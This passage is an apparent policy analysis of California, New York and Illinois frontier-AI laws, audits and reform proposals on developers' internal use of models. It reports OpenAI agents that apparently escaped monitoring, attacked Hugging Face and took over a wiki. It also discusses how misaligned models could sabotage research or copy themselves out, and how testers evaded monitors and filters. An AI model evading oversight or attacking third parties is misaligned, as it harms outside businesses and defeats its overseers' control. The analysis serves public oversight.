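California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not prevent or punish their reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. Illinois also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the state's act.

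Under the second ground, an employee who knew that the published framework misdescribed the company's monitoring could report the false statement without having to show that anyone was in danger.

However, few employees qualify. Someone on the team that monitors internal agents would be covered, but an engineer who used a coding agent and noticed that nobody was logging its actions probably would not be. General whistleblower law might still protect that engineer. Contractors are not covered, yet they may be the first to see that a safeguard is missing. For example, contractors used Anthropic's feedback platforms for almost a year while the biological-weapons filters were off.

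Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The developer has to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This process could lead the company to correct a misleading statement, but it does not alert the state.

New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on general employment law.

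### New York's register and regulator

Under the New York State Senate's text, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. The statement must name three contacts responsible for handling questions from the new office and other government bodies. The office will charge developers for its running costs, so its budget should depend less on legislators' yearly decisions.

New York's Department of Financial Services has quite narrow enforcement power, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes its rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. The department can fine a developer $1,000 a day ($365,000 over a year) for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for a false statement about safeguards.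 Illinois's agency has the same limited power to fine.

New York's rulemaking power could matter more. For example, the office might require developers to submit the evidence behind an internal-use summary or to state how many employees can use a helpful-only model. But the act doesn't expressly allow the office to inspect a company's systems, question staff or test a model, so it would mostly check one set of documents against another. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model.

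The department does not appear to have proposed any rules by early December 2026, so developers will probably have only the statute to follow when they start complying in January.

### What an Illinois audit could reveal

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings.

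The audit covers section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported them.

Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may make them read sensitive documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

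Suppose a framework states that a committee approves every request to use a helpful-only model. The auditor could compare the list of users with the committee's records and find that 30 of 200 users had no approval. If that deviation was material, the audit report would have to describe it and give the reason. The auditor could also compare an internal-use summary with the full assessment behind it, a document that none of the three acts expressly allows a state agency to demand.

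The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including which senior people are responsible and whether they have enough authority. It could therefore identify who approves internal use, which OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's published frameworks omit.

But the audit assesses compliance rather than safety. If the developer had promised in its framework only to "manage access according to risk", the 30 unapproved users might not be a deviation. An auditor who thought the monitoring was poor could recommend better ways of complying, but could find a violation only if the developer had promised more or made a misleading statement.

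An auditor's right of access covers "materials" and does not mention testing. An auditor could read a monitoring system's logs but might not be allowed to test the system by trying to evade it, as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic. Illinois requires auditors to have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, but a review of documents would make limited use of that expertise.

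Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The state's agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" those offices from public records requests. This implies that the offices may sometimes obtain unredacted reports, but the act does not specify how. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report might not appear until 2029.

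If a developer uses the same framework in Illinois, California and New York, a published finding from an Illinois audit that it broke a commitment would give the other two states' attorneys general evidence for their own cases.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 concerned safeguards on internal use. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cyberattack capability under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

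The accusation was about a release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) discusses these safeguards under internal deployment. OpenAI said that strong hacking skills could help a misaligned model sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, if the model could also work alone for long periods. The company had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard for internal deployment.

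The dispute was therefore about whether the framework required such a safeguard. OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the wording was "ambiguous", and that readers might think any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, replied that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

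OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also weak, because the company had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on substitutes. In the same system card, it wrote that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers had seen it make progress over tens of hours. This improvement doesn't prove that the model had crossed a threshold, but nobody could rule that out without a defined threshold.

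It is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding at the time. Nolan wrote in February that SB 53 had made OpenAI's commitments binding, but called the framework voluntary in a later article. OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, until 28 May. Before then, the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate for the framework SB 53 required. If it was not that framework, OpenAI may have had no compliant one, unless it had published another.

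The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. There was no public sign of a case about GPT-5.3-Codex by early December.

### Why a vague description is hard to prove false

The Attorney General would have had to establish what the framework required before winning a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. Contract law often resolves an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. A developer accused of making a false statement can also benefit from ambiguity by arguing that it reasonably and in good faith read its own words differently.

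OpenAI's framework at least linked a named capability level to particular safeguards, which gave critics something specific to dispute. A promise of "proportionate safeguards for internal use" would have been even harder to enforce, because OpenAI produced the main estimate of the risk. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* similarly argues that companies write the standards they are graded by, and that these standards are largely inadequate.

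### California's case against OpenAI

California's largest enforcement action so far on the safety of internally used models relies on older laws. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Attorney General opened an investigation in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

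The resulting lawsuit comes close to alleging false statements about internal safeguards. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during these tests, and for weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

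The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still rely on a violation of SB 53, because the unfair competition law lets it sue over business conduct that another law prohibits. SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, while the state is using the older laws to seek an injunction and an abatement order, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

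States without a frontier AI law can take a similar route. In August, the attorneys general of Iowa, Texas, Florida and 12 other states, none of them California, New York or Illinois, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They also asked it to stop internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

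They also told OpenAI to preserve its records, including its rules for safe evaluations and any staff complaints about safeguards, and warned that courts could punish it for failing to do so. Such records could be more revealing than a published framework because employees do not write them for the public.

### Whether a written record catches up with a developer

Defenders of disclosure laws can reply that even a loosely worded commitment leaves a written record that critics and courts can compare with the facts once they emerge. OpenAI's experience gives this reply some support. In February, the company tied its safeguards for internal deployment to long-range autonomy, a clearer rule than the original wording. In July, its models attacked Hugging Face for days without human direction. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, then pointed out that OpenAI could no longer use its February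 excuse, and asked where the safeguards were.

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted specialists who thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any such model further until it had specified adequate safeguards. It did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models had reached that level. The wording of this threshold also left room for dispute, because it refers to previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough.

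The record also helps only if someone can compare it with what happened inside the company. In July, that became possible because the models had attacked another business, which noticed and called the FBI. OpenAI's assurances might have gone unchallenged if its agents had escaped monitoring without harming an outsider. From 2028, an Illinois audit could uncover such a failure without an incident, but only if the developer had made a commitment precise enough to check.

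The threat of later exposure gives an honest company a reason to make sure its statements are true. It also adds to the incentive to write vaguely, since the assurances now causing OpenAI trouble in court are the ones specific enough for the state to contradict.

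## What changes have been proposed, and what are the arguments for and against them?

Most proposals would give regulators or the public more information about the models developers use internally. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models in training, two groups of researchers have designed regular reports on internal use, and members of Congress have drafted bills that would create a federal regulator. The main disagreements are over how much developers should publish and whether disclosure is enough without minimum safety standards.

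### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wrote that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed the law in 2025 and, according to Constantin, was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to it.

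OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's private data. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not bypass the company's own controls.

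SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents during training, but it requires them to monitor their models only if their own frameworks commit them to it. OpenAI's amendment would require monitoring whatever their frameworks say, which would be a bigger change than extending the law to models in training.

The proposed definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, and the word "could" would let it cover near misses. But it may not cover the incident in May when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, because they may not have compromised anything confidential. It would not cover a model that corrupted its successor's training data, because that would harm the model's own developer first.

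As reported, neither change would require developers to tell the state what their monitoring found. Unless legislators also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect an attack like the one in July and still have no clear duty to report it.

Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, called OpenAI's support for stronger safeguards striking given its earlier opposition. OpenAI said recent incidents showed the need for such protections and the importance of updating them. The amendment might also benefit the company commercially. By October it was monitoring all trial-and-error training runs for its most capable models, so a duty to monitor would cost it little and would also bind its competitors.

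### What California did next

OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and legislators do not appear to have adopted it. They passed two bills on independent checks, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the bills made California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with a law on independent verification of AI.

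The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the new legislation as creating a system for certifying organisations with enough expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend improvements. The legislation also sets standards for AI auditors' independence and integrity. Certified reviewers could help check internal safeguards, but SB 53 still does not require a developer to hire one, whereas Illinois will require this from 2028.

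On 18 September, Governor Newsom issued an executive order directing state agencies to draft new AI safety rules, including a "kill switch" of the kind in the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Two months later, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". An executive order cannot amend SB 53, so requiring private developers to meet a minimum standard for internal use would probably take another statute.

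California and dozens of countries are also considering mandatory audits. In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

### Regular reports on internal use

SB 53 requires periodic summaries but does not specify what goes in them. Charnock et al. and Delaney et al. have each proposed contents and a timetable for the summaries.

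Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer publish a report in general terms and give more sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. The developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. If it could not cover all 15 facts on their list, it would start with the four they judged most useful for the least burden.

They prefer a standalone report to a section in the system card for a new model. A section would be less work, but it might cover only the internal use that contributed to the new model. It could leave out a model the developer had used all year to run safety tests or research experiments.

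Delaney and colleagues designed a single report to satisfy California, New York and the EU. It would treat misbehaving AI models and malicious insiders separately, and give three kinds of evidence about each:

- Means: what a model could do, or how much more help an insider could get from it than from a public model.
- Motive: for models, results from tests that tempt them to misbehave and logs of actual misbehaviour; for people, vetting procedures and records of security violations.
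- Opportunity: the permissions that models and staff have, how the company monitors them, and how well its controls perform in tests.

The section on models would be suitable for a public summary. The section on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because it could show a malicious employee where the defences were weak. That annex would include the number of people at each level of access, such as how many employees can use a helpful-only model.

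Delaney and colleagues would have developers report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In each report, the developer would argue that the model was safe to use, and it would update the report when a change invalidated that argument. The report's length would depend on how much the risk had grown since the last one. If little had changed, a few pages confirming the earlier argument could be enough.

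| | SB 53 | Charnock and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | After a significant change, and at least every 90 days | When a substantially riskier model enters internal use, and when a change invalidates the safety argument |
| Contents | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | 15 listed facts, with priority for four subjects | Means, motive and opportunity, for models and for insiders |
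| Public part | None | General report, with redactions | Summary of the risks from misbehaving models |
| Confidential part | The whole summary | Sensitive details | Annex on insiders |

The difference would matter for the developer in the earlier example, which gave staff a helpful-only model in February and connected it to training code in April. Under SB 53, the developer might have no new assessment to summarise after the April change. Under either proposal, it should report the change, because a model that can edit training code can do harm that the February report did not cover.

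A weakness of both proposals is that the developer decides whether a change is significant or has undermined its safety argument. A fixed deadline limits how long the developer can postpone that decision. Charnock and colleagues would also make developers report new kinds of sensitive work even when they believe the existing safety argument covers them. They acknowledge that frequent changes could tempt companies to rush their reports.

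### Whether disclosure is enough without standards

Better reports would still leave each developer free to choose weak safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025). It argued that SB 53 has no way to verify compliance, no minimum standards, no means of updating the rules and no power to respond to an emergency. In its view, a company could lawfully announce that it does "essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

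The group also wrote that SB 53 would not require a developer that identified a catastrophic risk to reduce it. That is slightly too strong, because the developer's own framework may commit it to reducing the risk, at least until it publishes a weaker version.

State legislators have since addressed some of these criticisms. Illinois added audits, and New York gave its regulator power to make rules. But New York's 2026 amendment also removed the RAISE Act's requirement for reasonable safeguards, which Americans for Responsible Innovation had praised. None of the three acts appears to let an agency order a developer to stop using a dangerous model internally.

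Defenders of SB 53's approach reply that legislators do not yet know which safeguards to require. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that acting too early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. To address both risks, SB 53 has companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, which governments can check and use to write better rules later. John Bailey also prefers transparency to prescriptive rules in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws.

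The argument depends on verification, which is the weakest part of California's law. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but Cal OES cannot demand the assessment behind a summary or test a model. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the report also warned that transparency alone was insufficient and called for independent verification.

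Singer and colleagues agree that California has more to do. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. That last recommendation mainly concerns internal use, since a company could automate its research without releasing the model that did the work.

Some of the report's contributors now have a direct stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another contributor, now works at Cal OES, so the office has at least one employee who has studied how to implement the law.

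A legislature could also require a result without prescribing a technology. For instance, it could require developers to measure how often their monitoring catches test attempts at sabotage and to report the rate confidentially. That rule would still apply if monitoring methods changed, although someone would have to decide which tests were realistic.

### Bills in Congress and attempts to override state laws

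Three proposals before Congress would go further than disclosure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would probably reveal the most about internal use, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If approval were required only for release, a company could still use the model internally without it. Representative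 Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it seems unlikely to require a minimum level of internal safeguards.

Kwon and Casper found that an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would have models tested for scheming and loss of control but could be enforced only when a company released a model. This would limit its effect on models used only inside the company. Regulators could ask for code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which companies to ask.

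Congress could also override the state laws. In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the main protections of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from regulating separately, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, and have it measure how far AI systems are improving themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the blueprint.

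By August, according to Syzov, OpenAI was describing the first stage of this idea, in which states would respond to the lack of substantial federal legislation by adopting compatible protections that could later become a national standard. There has also been pressure in Washington for less regulation. WilmerHale notes that leading AI executives met President Trump at the end of September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation.

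None of the three pending proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer. The argument for overriding them is that developers would have one set of rules and one agency to report to. For internal use, this would reduce their work only modestly, because the three states require almost the same framework and summaries. The loss could be larger, because if Congress chose California's text as the national rule, developers would no longer face New York's requirement for detail, rulemaking by New York's regulator, or Illinois's audits.

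Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that states can revise a law in the next session, while Congress may take years even when most members agree. It therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which developers are covered and what they report.

### The case for publishing more

Publication would let outsiders look for weaknesses that a company or regulator had missed. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their filters. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used those findings to strengthen their safeguards. But the testers had confidential access, so the example supports sharing details with experts more than publishing them.

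Public reports would also let customers, employees and investors compare developers, for example by how much of its agents' code each one reviews. A company might then improve its safeguards to avoid coming last. Comparison requires developers to answer the same questions and use common definitions, including for what counts as a review. Delaney and colleagues' template would help with this.

The strongest argument for publishing California's internal-use summaries is that legislators may otherwise never see them. Singer and colleagues value SB 53 because it should produce evidence for future laws, but the summaries go to Cal OES, which has no express power to pass them to legislators. The state could solve part of this problem without full publication by releasing anonymised totals or letting Cal OES brief the legislature in private.

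People outside the company also have a stake in its internal decisions. Kwon and Casper argue that the models a developer uses for research today shape what products it will sell later, and how soon. A company could therefore make choices that affect everyone even if every product it sells is safe.

### The case against, and the replies

Disclosure could weaken security, because a detailed account of monitoring could show an intruder, or a misaligned model, what the monitors miss. This is a good reason to put such details in a confidential annex, but it does not apply to every fact. For example, a statement that engineers review 5% of changes to training code might embarrass a company without revealing which changes they skip. Regulators would also have to protect what they receive, since reports from every major developer would together be an attractive target for hackers.

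Reports could reveal trade secrets, such as how a company uses AI in research or that it has a new model months from release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only broad categories of use and delaying details about the model's origins until after its release. Delay works well for a model that customers will eventually get, but less well for one that stays in-house, because the company could claim indefinitely that the details are trade secrets.

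One objection to public disclosure is that it could encourage developers to race. If a developer announced that it had moved most of its computing power to automated research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would share figures on computing use only with regulators or with evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. The objection is weaker for safeguards, because competition to improve them could be helpful. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could point to a competitor's weaker practices to justify its own.

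Public disclosure may lead employees to write less frankly or avoid looking for problems. SB 53 makes this risk worse because a developer can reduce its reporting by making fewer assessments. Confidential review helps employees write frankly, but to stop companies from avoiding assessments, a law would also have to require them.

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their proposal. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models, and less once it can reuse test results and the summaries it already sends to the states. Tests of AI research ability are expensive to run reliably, so a duty to repeat them every 90 days could be a real burden. But the duty would fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, and a developer that cannot list the models its staff use also has a safety problem.

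Disclosure requirements may face a First Amendment objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California applied this limit to two of the state's disclosure laws. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it held that the state probably could not make online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it took a similar view of reports on how social media companies define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Keeping reports confidential would not necessarily answer the objection, since the law in *NetChoice* required businesses to give their reports only to the state.

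The best reply is that those laws asked companies for opinions about contested content, most of it written by other people. A report on internal safeguards would describe the developer's own conduct, and courts have generally allowed governments to require factual, uncontroversial information about a company's products. So California could more easily defend requiring a developer to disclose how many employees can use a helpful-only model than requiring its opinion on whether the risk is acceptable.
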